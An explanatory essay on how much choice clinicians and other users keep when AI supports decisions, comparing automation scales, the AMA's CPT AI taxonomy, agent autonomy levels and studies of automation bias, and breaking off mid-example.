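# Degrees of human choice in decisions made with AI, with clinical decision support as the main case

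## What it means to keep a choice when an AI helps decide

Computers now contribute to many decisions that people once made alone. A recruiter reads applications in an order set by software, a loan officer looks at a credit score, and a doctor opens an X-ray on which a program has outlined a suspicious patch. Sometimes the person still decides everything. At the other extreme, a spam filter removes messages from an inbox without anyone's approval, an example given in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Most systems fall between these extremes, and their designers have considerable freedom to choose where. A person's discretion is the choice they keep over the outcome once the AI system has produced its output.

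Medicine offers many examples, partly because hospitals have used decision software for decades and partly because researchers can often check a diagnosis against what the patient turned out to have. Such software is called clinical decision support. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, the US government's introduction to the subject, describes it as a digital tool that filters information about a particular person and provides it at a useful moment. The term covers tools as different as reminders, record summaries, note templates, ready-made sets of orders and help with diagnosis. One therefore has to look at which part of the decision the software does to tell how much choice the clinician keeps.

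### The steps of a decision

It helps to split a decision into five steps: gathering information, interpreting it, listing the options, choosing one, and acting on the choice.

In an invented case, a 74-year-old man comes to an emergency department at night, short of breath. He may have heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs; pneumonia, an infection of the lung; or a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lung and blocked an artery. Doctors treat heart failure with drugs that drain fluid, pneumonia with antibiotics and a clot with blood thinners. The wrong treatment delays the right one and can itself do harm. The clinician asks about his symptoms, listens to his chest and orders blood tests and an X-ray. She reads the X-ray as showing fluid, weighs the three diagnoses, chooses one and gives a drug.

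An AI system can be used at any of these points. A chatbot can take the history before she arrives, a program can mark fluid on the X-ray, a model can rank the diagnoses or name one, and a pump can deliver the drug. In *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) divide diagnosis in much the same way, into identifying the symptoms that need explaining, collecting further evidence, and settling on a diagnosis or a set of plausible ones. They point out that different kinds of system can help with each step. The steps are more a tool for analysis than a description of how people think, since experienced clinicians may skip some of them and go by intuition, as *Theory and Practice of Integrating Machine Learning and Conventional Statistics* observes.

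*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) draws on discussions with the specialist dispatchers who send critical-care teams to emergencies. The dispatchers were reluctant to have an algorithm suggest the dispatch itself. They wanted to see the intermediate steps they would have gone through on their own, and they thought a human check was meaningful only if the person checking had reviewed the information from the call. These preferences don't show whether such a design would produce better dispatches.

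### One model, six outputs

Suppose an AI model uses the breathless man's record, blood results and X-ray to estimate a 55% chance of heart failure, 30% of pneumonia, 10% of a clot and 5% of anything else. These numbers are invented too. In all that follows, the model stays the same and only the form in which the hospital delivers the result changes.

The hospital may show the clinician a risk score, here the probabilities themselves, or a measurement, such as the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. She can still choose any option, including ordering a scan, asking a colleague, treating two conditions at once or disregarding the figures. She can also use information the model lacked. Suppose the patient mentions a swollen calf that nobody had entered in the record, and such swelling is three times as common in similar patients with a clot as in those without one. The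 odds of a clot were 10 to 90. Multiplying them by three gives 30 to 90, a probability of 25%, which may well change which test she orders next.

A two-item shortlist would include heart failure and pneumonia but leave out the clot, although the model gave it a one in ten chance. A lenient shortlist still lets the clinician pick a diagnosis from outside it. A strict one makes her choose one of the two, even though, by the model's own estimates, the right answer is missing for 15 of every 100 such patients.

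The format of an AI's answer can matter a great deal on its own. In *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, Zakynthinos, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems the details of 200 breathless patients at an Athens hospital, half with heart failure and half with lung disease. They scored whether each system put heart failure first and whether it listed heart failure among the top three diagnoses. ChatGPT Plus put heart failure first for 87 of the 100 patients who had it and, wrongly, for 14 of the 100 who did not. The top-three lists caught more of the true cases, between 90 and 97 depending on the system, but often wrongly included heart failure, for 30 of the 100 patients without it with ChatGPT Plus and 85 with standard ChatGPT. A longer list therefore misses fewer cases, but it also rules out less and leaves the clinician more sorting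 to do. The exact figures deserve caution, because the two versions of ChatGPT differed this widely despite running on the same named model. No clinician used the answers to treat a patient.

A recommendation gives the clinician one diagnosis, in this case heart failure. She can accept it or override it, which means making any other decision. She can't tell whether the model's estimated probability of heart failure was 55% or 95%, so when she learns that the patient has a swollen calf, she has no figure to revise.

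A draft note covers more of the steps in a decision. It records the history, gives heart failure as the diagnosis and plans a dose of a fluid-draining drug, an ultrasound of the heart in the morning and a bed on the cardiac ward. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US medical device regulator, describes similar software that writes a treatment plan for a professional to review, revise and finalise. The clinician can change any line, discard the note or sign it unchanged, and nothing happens until she signs. But the draft contains many small choices, and she has to notice each one to make it herself.

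The hospital could instead let the drug order go ahead unless somebody stops it. The order appears on the clinician's screen with a ten-minute countdown and then passes to the nurse. The clinician can still veto it, but if she does nothing because she is busy with another patient, the order takes effect, whereas an unsigned draft would not.

Finally, the system may carry out the order without review, for instance through a pump already connected to the patient's vein. The clinician then has no choice about that dose, though she may discover it later and treat the effects, and the hospital can switch the system off for future patients. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) gives examples of where medicine could go this far, including an insulin pump that combines sensor readings with data on the wearer's activity, learns the wearer's patterns and doses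 accordingly.

### Intermediate outputs, advice and automation

An intermediate structured output is an AI product in a fixed form (a score, a measurement, an extracted finding, a list, a draft) that a person uses to reach the final decision but that does not settle it. The breathless man's probabilities, the shortlist and the draft note are all examples. Pure advice is an answer the person can accept or reject, such as "heart failure" given alone. Full automation, as with the pump, leaves no human choice in the case. The order with a countdown is close to full automation because it takes effect by default and the clinician can only stop it. Engineers have drawn up numbered scales for this range, but these distinctions are enough to start with.

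One argument for intermediate outputs is that they are easier to check. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, observes that a laboratory analyser supplies data for the clinician to interpret, whereas current AI systems supply interpretations. A doctor can check an outlined patch on an image with little effort by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as reaching it. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI has helped clinicians more in spotting abnormalities than in open-ended diagnosis, but calls it a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

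Another argument, which *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) sets out in a mathematical model, is based on what the person knows and the machine does not. In the model, an algorithm processes everything in a file, such as a job application, and selects a few features. A manager with limited attention sees only those features and then decides. The case for this arrangement is that the manager has private information and preferences that a recommended action may not reflect, so a few relevant details she can verify may serve her better than a recommendation.

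The same model also shows why the boundary between intermediate outputs and advice is disputed. The manager sees only what the algorithm has selected, and the paper assumes that she and the algorithm's designer want the same thing. If they don't, whoever controls the selection can steer the decision without recommending anything. A score can also steer the decision, perhaps as strongly as a recommendation. For example, "heart failure, 92%" in red type is hard to tell apart from an instruction to treat heart failure.

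An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, on cases similar to the running example, supports part of this worry. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73%, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The AI model estimated these likelihoods but did not recommend an action. With a standard model and explanations of its predictions, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points. With a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, it fell by 11.3 points, as Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports. Estimates therefore misled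 clinicians even without a recommended action. No group received a plain recommendation instead, so the experiment does not show whether estimates or recommendations influence clinicians more.

In its 2022 guidance, summarised in JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the FDA said that people may be more likely to over-rely on software that gives a single specific answer than on software that gives a list of options. Whether or not the agency is right, the format of an output determines only what the clinician is allowed to do with it.

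### Formal and exercised discretion

Formal discretion is what the rules and the interface allow the person to choose. It consists of the option set, which is the alternatives the person can select, and any right to edit, refuse or stop. An observer can see formal discretion on the screen, but not exercised discretion, which is how far the person's own judgement actually changes the outcome.

Two doctors might both accept an AI's suggested diagnosis of heart failure. One has examined the patient's legs and would have rejected the diagnosis if she had found a swollen calf. The other has a full waiting room and accepts whatever the system suggests. Formally, both were equally free to reject the diagnosis, and their entries in the record are identical. Over a hundred patients, though, only the first doctor will change any outcomes.

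People often approve a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skill to judge the individual case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* discusses this as rubber-stamping. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a system can shape the judgement itself by shifting a person's attention and confidence, without changing who is responsible for the final decision. Kempt and colleagues argue that a physician who departs from the system's diagnosis may feel that the burden of proof has shifted to her, because she has to justify herself against a machine that cannot take responsibility for its own errors.

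Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt appeared. The clinician makes an error of commission if she follows the model's suggestion and treats heart failure despite the swollen calf, and an error of omission if she never orders a scan for a clot because the shortlist did not include one. The bias can even lead clinicians to reverse their own correct decisions, according to the literature that *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reviews.

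Frequent overrides do not prove that people are using their judgement, either. *Deciding with the machine* describes a ward nurse who, after weeks of false alarms, reflexively dismisses her third alert of the night for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). She has used her formal freedom to disagree with the system, but with hardly any thought.

### Why the degree of choice matters

People care about how much choice remains with the person partly because they want better decisions. They hope for complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, an AI model and a group of physicians checked chest X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. The model was 84.7% accurate and the physicians were 80.8% accurate, so complementarity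 would require a team accuracy above 84.7%. A team that reached 83% would improve on the physicians but still do worse than the model alone.

Access to an AI does not automatically improve a physician's decisions. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% with conventional resources and 76% when they also had GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians therefore gained little from the model's ability, though that model is now several generations old and six written cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

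The other reason is accountability. Patients want someone who can explain a decision, take a complaint about it and bear the consequences if it was careless. When a clinician reasons unaided, that person is licensed and identifiable. Sánchez argues that algorithmic support spreads accountability across the developer, the hospital that installed the system and the clinician who used it.

These two aims can conflict. If a hospital cared only about accuracy and trusted a gap like the one between 76% and 92%, it would have grounds for taking the choice away from its doctors. Nobody on the ward would then have judged the case or be able to give reasons for the decision. Having a doctor sign off without judging the case would not fix this, because she would answer for a decision she had not really made. Even when she does judge for herself, she may be liable, as Sánchez notes, both for following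 a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one.

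## Scales that grade the human share

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers comes from research on undersea machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their arms and sensors. It described ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. Later writers mostly use the compact version from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column applies each level to the breathless man in the emergency department.

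| Level | What the computer does | The breathless man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action | The clinician works alone |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of alternatives | The screen lists every diagnosis and its treatment |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | The shortlist of heart failure and pneumonia |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The recommendation, "heart failure" |
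| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The draft note, whose orders go out when she signs |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The drug order with a ten-minute countdown |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The pump gives a dose and sends her a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The pump gives a dose and keeps a log she can open |
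| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The pump's software selects which doses to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The pump gives doses with no report and no way to intervene |

The risk score is the only output without an obvious place on this scale. Probabilities for all the diagnoses somewhat resemble level 2, because the screen shows every possibility. But a measurement of how well the heart pumps lists no alternatives. The only level without alternatives is level 1, and the measurement doesn't fit there because it may help the doctor by changing the diagnosis, while at level 1 the computer gives no help.

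The list also uses different criteria at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in what lets the action go ahead, and levels 7 to 10 mainly in what the person is told afterwards. A hospital could easily have a system that fits two levels at once. Suppose the screen shows three diagnoses, and treatment for the top one starts in ten minutes unless the clinician picks another. That system is at level 3 by the number of options and at level 6 by what happens if she does nothing.

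### A separate level for each stage

The main change in the 2000 paper was to grade four functions separately instead of giving a whole system a single level. The functions are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out, and a computer can take over each to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

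A high degree of automation means something different in each function. In acquiring information, a program with little automation might highlight the abnormal blood results, while a highly automated one might hide the normal results. In analysis, a less automated program might project the patient's oxygen level over the next hour, while a more automated one might combine twenty measurements into a single number. The ten levels most naturally fit the third function, selecting a decision.

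The six outputs for the breathless man all come from the same model, so they are alike in the first two functions. A score or a measurement performs only those two. A shortlist also does part of the selecting, and a recommendation does all of it, subject to refusal. The draft note selects a diagnosis, a drug, a test and a ward, and prepares the orders to carry them out. The countdown order selects a drug and sends the instruction, but a nurse still gives the drug. The pump performs every function, including giving the drug.

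With four stages, the score can be classified properly, as having a lot of automated analysis and no automated selection. But the stages don't measure how much of the analysis the clinician can see. The recommendation is based on the same probabilities as the score, yet a clinician who receives it sees none of them.

Counts of medical devices show why it helps to separate the stage from the degree of independence. Of 49 machine-learning devices that the FDA had approved by February 2020, 4 helped acquire information (for example, by sharpening MRI scans), 14 analysed it, 29 selected a decision and 2 acted. Software that measures the volume of brain structures counted as analysis. Software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram counted as selecting a decision, on the reasoning that marking a spot involves deciding that it may be cancer.

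Yet only 14 of the 49 devices counted as deciding autonomously, most of them programs that alert a specialist to an urgent scan. Another 12 supplied information that clinicians could use directly. The other 23 were assistive, meaning the clinician had to confirm the output or make the decision. Two raters sorted the devices independently and agreed almost perfectly on these three grades (0.97, where 1 is full agreement), but less well on the stage (0.7). The grades are based on the devices' approved descriptions and instructions, so they capture only formal discretion.

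*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) extends this work to 104 devices from May 2021 to April 2023. It classifies 52% as assistive, 27% as supplying autonomous information and 21% as making autonomous decisions. The corresponding shares in the earlier set were 47%, 24% and 29%. With samples of this size, the lower share of autonomous decisions could easily be due to chance. Since 99 of the 104 devices worked on images, the figures are a poor guide to language models that write notes or answer questions.

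### The scale in American billing codes

The medical scale with the most practical effect is part of a billing system. American doctors report their services using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of codes that the American Medical Association maintains and insurers use to pay claims. A developer who wants a new code for a service involving AI applies to the CPT Editorial Panel. Appendix S of the code set guides the panel in deciding whether the code should describe the software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous.

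The panel accepted a revised version in May 2026. According to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the code set had one AI-classified code when the appendix was introduced in 2021, and the panel has now accepted 43, for code years 2021 to 2028. They cover heart disease, cancer, eye disease and insulin dosing, among other uses. Most codes for AI services are temporary, which lets researchers collect data on a service before it meets the evidence standard for a permanent code.

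AMA's *CPT Appendix S* now defines the categories by what the software puts out and what role the output plays in care.

| Category | Software output | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, with no derived parameter and no conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A derived parameter, such as a score, index or class, with no conclusion | Uses the parameter in reaching a conclusion |
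| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended definitive diagnosis or specific treatment | Judges it, then implements or rejects it |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommended action that will go ahead | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it beforehand |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that the software starts automatically | Reviews the results and intervenes if necessary |

Augmentative software, unlike assistive software, produces a derived parameter, which the AMA defines as an output that is a quantity or a category. To count as augmentative, the output must also differ in kind from the input, so adding, averaging or measuring is not enough. It should be equivalent to a measure clinicians already use or, if new, have a demonstrated effect on how they manage patients.

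An output is autonomous rather than augmentative if it states a conclusion, such as "this is heart failure" instead of a 55% risk of heart failure. If the clinician does nothing, an autonomous recommendation lapses at Level I, while at Level II the action goes ahead. At Level III, she can step in only once the action has begun. The breathless man's recommendation and draft note would therefore be Level I, the countdown order Level II and the pump Level III.

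A recommendation can be called autonomous even if it can be refused, because the label means that the software gets from its input to a conclusion without a clinician taking part. We can learn little from the label about who controls the treatment.

The earlier text, as printed in AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), described the work of "the machine". An assistive machine detected data, an augmentative one analysed or quantified it, and an autonomous one interpreted it. Over four years of applications, people found the border between assistive and augmentative hard to apply, so the new text uses the test of a derived parameter. The earlier version required a clinician to interpret and report the output of both assistive and augmentative software, but the new one requires this only for assistive software. It treats a doctor's work with an augmentative output as typically part of another service, such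 as a consultation or planning an operation.

The earlier text gave a likelihood of disease as an example of an autonomous conclusion, but the new one lists "likelihood of" and "risk for" among the phrases that an assistive output may contain. Wording about likelihood has therefore moved from the top category to the bottom one, although a likelihood given as a number would presumably be a score and so augmentative.

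Some outputs remain hard to classify. Suppose the screen shows "heart failure, 55%" beside "treatment threshold, 50%" (an invented figure). The 55% alone is augmentative, and an instruction to start the drug would be Level I. With the threshold, the software has not stated a conclusion, but the clinician only has to notice that 55 is more than 50. AMA accepts that an autonomous interpretation can consist partly of putting an output in the context of practice guidelines, which points towards Level I. But it also expects an autonomous output to establish a diagnosis or recommend a specific action, and a general threshold arguably does neither. A reasonable reading is that the output is augmentative if the threshold is the same for every patient and Level I if the software sets it for the individual patient. The effect on the clinician may be similar in both cases, particularly if the number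 turns red above 50.

A plain measurement, such as the width in centimetres of the heart's shadow on an X-ray, is even harder to classify. It is a quantity, so it meets the definition of a derived parameter, which assistive software does not produce. But measuring alone does not make software augmentative, so the width fits neither category if the definitions are read literally.

The earlier Level I covered software that offered diagnosis or management "options", which describes a shortlist well. The new Level I requires a definitive diagnosis or a specific action, and two candidate diagnoses are not definitive. A shortlist might now count as a category, and so as augmentative. The classification does not depend on whether the clinician can choose a diagnosis outside the list. Software that prevents her from choosing a clot could therefore rank as less autonomous than software that suggests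 heart failure but lets her choose any diagnosis.

Other medical scales place their main boundary elsewhere. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) grades each function of a dental system separately, from 0 to 5. The most important step is from level 2 to level 3, where software moves from informing the dentist to carrying out tasks. Risk scores, diagnostic probabilities and draft designs for prosthetics are all at level 2, "advisory", because nothing happens until the dentist approves. A recommended diagnosis that the dentist can refuse is therefore advisory on Shujaat's scale but autonomous on the AMA's. Shujaat cautions that the scale has had no empirical validation.

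Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, reserve the highest of their three levels for a system that runs a whole clinical workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling the follow-up. They judge that no current medical system fully meets that standard. On the AMA's scale, an insulin pump that sets its own doses could be at the highest level while doing a single task. Comparing two products by their level is therefore risky unless the levels come from the same scale.

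### Grading agents by the user's role

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, for example by searching the web, running code and writing documents. One request can involve hundreds of small decisions, so asking who makes "the" decision makes little sense. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) look instead at the user's role over the whole task. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and distinguish five user roles.

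Their example is a user who asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. The model and its tools stay the same whichever role she takes. As an operator, she plans the work herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she wants it to. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks, such as analysing the data, and can take over the agent's work at any point.

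As a consultant, the user gives feedback while the agent leads. She can comment on the plan, pause the work and request changes, but she may be unable to edit the output or take control. If she is an approver, the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs a password or permission for something consequential. As an observer, she can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

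Moving the user from consultant to approver is like replacing an open question with a recommendation. An agent may ask a consultant what she wants from the final report, whereas it asks an approver to confirm its choice of a casual document in bullet points and offers other formats only if she says no.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose the level of autonomy and need not let it rise with the agent's ability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs unattended. They also worry that approvers will lose interest and approve actions without checking them, in which case an agent that needs one click before it does something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

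Their proposed way of measuring autonomy fits this argument less well, because it partly measures ability. A tester first runs the agent with no help. If the agent falls short of a set pass mark, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The least human involvement it needs to pass determines its level. An agent designed to stop and ask would fail the first round and correctly get a lower level, but a weak agent designed never to ask would get a lower level too.

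*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts all five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. The vocabulary can be confusing, as the side-by-side comparison in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows. One scale there describes the AI as a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user as a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

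The roles don't translate neatly into the older levels either. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) builds five levels of its own from four kinds of authority and matches each to an indicative range on the ten-level list. None of the five roles fits the countdown order from the emergency department, because an approver has to say yes and an observer can only shut everything down. A 1995 scale by Endsley and Kiris did have a level for it, which MITRE, a US research organisation, describes as one where the system decides and acts and the human can only veto.

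### Is one line the wrong shape?

Some researchers think these difficulties come from trying to rank all designs on a single scale. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a scale running from human control to computer automation leads designers to assume that more of one must mean less of the other. He instead uses two axes, one for human control and one for automation. Playing the piano involves high control and low automation, while an airbag has low control and high automation because no one has time to intervene. He usually aims for designs that are high on both, such as a surgical robot that lets surgeons make finer cuts than they could by hand.

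Shneiderman also shows how automation can take away control that people believe they have. Boeing fitted its 737 MAX aircraft with software that could act on the flight controls, but did not describe it in the user manual or train pilots to switch to manual override. He also reports Sheridan's own remark in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

The two axes are an improvement, but they escape the trade-off partly because "control" covers several things. Suppose a pump calculates each dose itself, within limits the clinician sets, and shows her the next dose in advance. It is highly automated, and she has a good deal of control over the treatment. But the pump, not the clinician, determines any dose she doesn't look at. The trade-off therefore remains for individual decisions, even if her control over the treatment as a whole has grown.

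Critics disagree about what should replace the line. Johnson and colleagues regard the person and the computer as interdependent partners. They want designers to work out, for each task, what each partner must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are partners or teammates.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning criticize the scales on more empirical grounds. They are responding to David Kaber, an engineer who has worked on such scales and opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* (described in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*). The levels are supposed to help designers predict how people will perform. The usual prediction is that more automation improves routine work but leaves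 people less aware of what is happening and less able to cope when the automation fails.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found support for this. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 tested anyone other than students. They compared those four with their own experiment, which tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. The correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was zero in three of the five experiments, strongly negative in one and perfectly positive in one. In their own experiment, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening) increased with automation.

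Five studies with such different tasks can't show that the prediction is false. Defenders have since objected that the pair's work had low statistical power, so it could have missed a real effect. But the comparison shows that most of the support came from students doing laboratory tasks, which is a weak basis for predicting what experienced clinicians will do.

Practitioners have had trouble with the levels as well. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that wrote rigid levels of automation into their policies. Several airlines dropped the levels after finding that pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which form no simple hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

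By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber concedes in the paper they are answering that the experiments are inconsistent. He defends the levels as handy and as the best thing researchers can currently offer designers, who should not lose them before there is a replacement. He cites the car industry's adoption of levels for automated driving as evidence that they are useful. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, calls for descriptions of how people respond to particular levels, as a foundation for more detailed design frameworks. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a tool that predicts poorly is not handy, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep it.

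Mica Endsley, who helped develop several of the scales, defends them in a more modest form. She calls level of automation "a key aspect" of design in the title of her 2018 article, listed by SA Technologies. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she treats the level as one of three choices, along with which function to automate and when. Parasuraman and colleagues had already proposed something similar. This view also has some experimental support. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which Endsley wrote with Kaber, found that the effects depended on which part of a task the computer took over.

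She also has a reason not to abandon levels altogether. In *From Here to Autonomy*, she describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about what is happening, and are less able to take over, as a system becomes more automated and more reliable. If that is right, the amount of automation matters even when the operator is formally free to intervene.

The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of the levels. There is little evidence that the levels predict performance in a hospital. "Level 6" is quick and reasonably clear shorthand for a design if everyone knows which list it comes from. But a single number leaves out too much to describe how much choice a clinician keeps, as the trouble with scores and shortlists shows.

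### Five questions in place of one number

A description of a design can cover several things separately: which options the person can still select, how hard it is to depart from what the system has put forward, how much time there is, what information the person can see, and who acts, especially if the person does nothing. For four of the system's outputs about the breathless man, the description might look like this if the hospital requires a written reason for every override.

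| Question | Risk score | Strict shortlist | Refusable recommendation | Countdown order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options left | All | Heart failure or pneumonia | All | All, if she stops the order in time |
| Cost of departing | None, as it proposes nothing | Leaving the list is impossible | A written reason | Noticing the order and cancelling it |
| Time | Until she decides | Until she decides | Until she decides | Ten minutes |
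| Information shown | A probability for each diagnosis | Two diagnoses | One diagnosis | One drug order |
| Who acts | The clinician | The clinician | The clinician | The system, unless she stops it |

The ten-level list puts any shortlist at level 3 and any recommendation at level 4, so a shortlist always counts as leaving more to the person. Comparing the options left reverses that order, because the strict shortlist allows two diagnoses and the recommendation allows all of them. If we compare the information shown, the shortlist again leaves more to the clinician, because it shows that pneumonia is a serious possibility. The two are equal on time and on who acts.

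The model estimates that of every 100 patients like the breathless man, 30 have pneumonia and 15 have a diagnosis missing from the shortlist. The shortlist shows the clinician pneumonia, whereas with the recommendation she has to think of it herself. But the recommendation leaves her free to find a diagnosis that isn't listed, while the strict shortlist does not. A rank on a scale leaves out what determines which design is better: how often she would think of pneumonia unprompted, how often she would spot a clot, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

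Overriding a recommendation can also become harder while the options stay the same. Suppose the hospital requires a senior colleague to countersign every override. The recommendation would still be at level 4, and the clinician could still choose any diagnosis. But at three in the morning, with the colleague asleep at home, she might give up on investigating a clot almost as often as if the system had blocked it.

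## Outputs that inform without recommending

In principle, a risk score leaves the breathless man's clinician freer than most of the other outputs do, because every option stays open and she has no proposal to reject, but it also leaves her more work. Other outputs that don't name a choice have the same effects, although each leaves her a different part of the work.

| Output | What goes in | What comes out | What the clinician still has to do |
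|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | An ultrasound of the heart | The share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat | Work out what the figure means for this patient |
| Outlined region | A chest X-ray | A line around a suspicious patch | Judge whether the patch is real, name its cause and search the rest of the image |
| Risk score | The record, blood results and X-ray | The probability of a stated condition or event | Add what the model lacked and decide how high a risk justifies acting |
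| Extracted findings | A long record or written report | A few facts taken from it | Judge how much each fact counts and whether anything is missing |
| Evidence for and against | The patient's data and a diagnosis to test | Findings that favour the diagnosis and findings that oppose it | Choose which diagnoses to test and weigh the evidence |

### The work each output leaves

Of these outputs, a measurement is the furthest from a decision. If it shows that the man's heart pumps weakly, heart failure is more likely, but a normal figure doesn't rule it out, because some failing hearts pump normally but fill poorly. The clinician has to know that herself. An outline on an X-ray is closer to a diagnosis, since it marks a patch as possibly abnormal. She can easily check that patch, but it takes more discipline to search the rest of the image for patches the software missed and left unmarked.

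Someone still has to decide whether a risk score is high enough to act on. Suppose that missing a clot does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary scan (an invented ratio). If the probability of a clot is p, a scan is worthwhile when 9 × p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 10%. The breathless man's initial 10% is exactly at that threshold, and the 25% he reached because of his swollen calf is above it. The threshold should be higher for a patient with failing kidneys, whom the dye used in the scan could harm, even if the score is the same. An organisation that applies one cut-off to everybody doesn't weigh these harms for each patient, and under European law the score itself can then count as the decision.

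Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, report that the kidney specialists and obstetricians they consulted rejected single risk scores because these didn't show how the disease had developed. The team's system, AICare, plots a patient's risk across visits and lists the factors behind it, and the user can open the trend for each factor. Sixteen clinicians worked through cases with and without AICare. They reported less mental effort and more confidence with it, but their accuracy stayed about the same, so the added confidence is not obviously an improvement. AICare also writes a diagnostic recommendation, so the study can't separate the effect of the information from that of the recommendation.

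Extracted findings can lead a clinician to count the same evidence twice. The model's 55% for heart failure already reflects the fluid on the X-ray. If the clinician then reads "fluid on the X-ray" in a list of findings, and believes it is three times as common in heart failure as in the alternatives, she may multiply the odds by three. That changes the odds from 55 to 45 into 165 to 45 and raises her estimate to 79% without any new evidence.

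*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to pick out only findings that add useful information to an existing score. The model receives a radiology report and an image model's estimated probability of heart trouble, and returns a short list of findings, such as an enlarged heart outline. The researchers value a list by how much better a person's best possible decision is with the score and the list than with the score alone, so a finding that the score already reflects has no value. During training, the model earned no reward for a finding that was absent from the report, and full reward for an empty list if no finding would have helped.

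In a test where the researchers deliberately kept two findings out of the score, the model recovered both. But their decision experiment with people was about moderating online content. For the medical version, they interviewed one cardiologist and one internist, and two interviews don't establish that such lists improve diagnosis.

### How highlighting helps and how it misleads

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* also examines this kind of selection, using a model of a busy manager. Suppose the algorithm shows a clinician ten of a hundred test results. She knows how such results usually turn out, so she fills in the other ninety with her best guesses and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The designer looks for the selection rule that minimizes her loss.

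To see what a good rule can achieve, suppose each of the hundred tests independently has a 20% chance of being abnormal. An abnormal result counts as 1 and a normal one as 0. The loss is the squared difference between her guess and the actual result, summed over all the tests.

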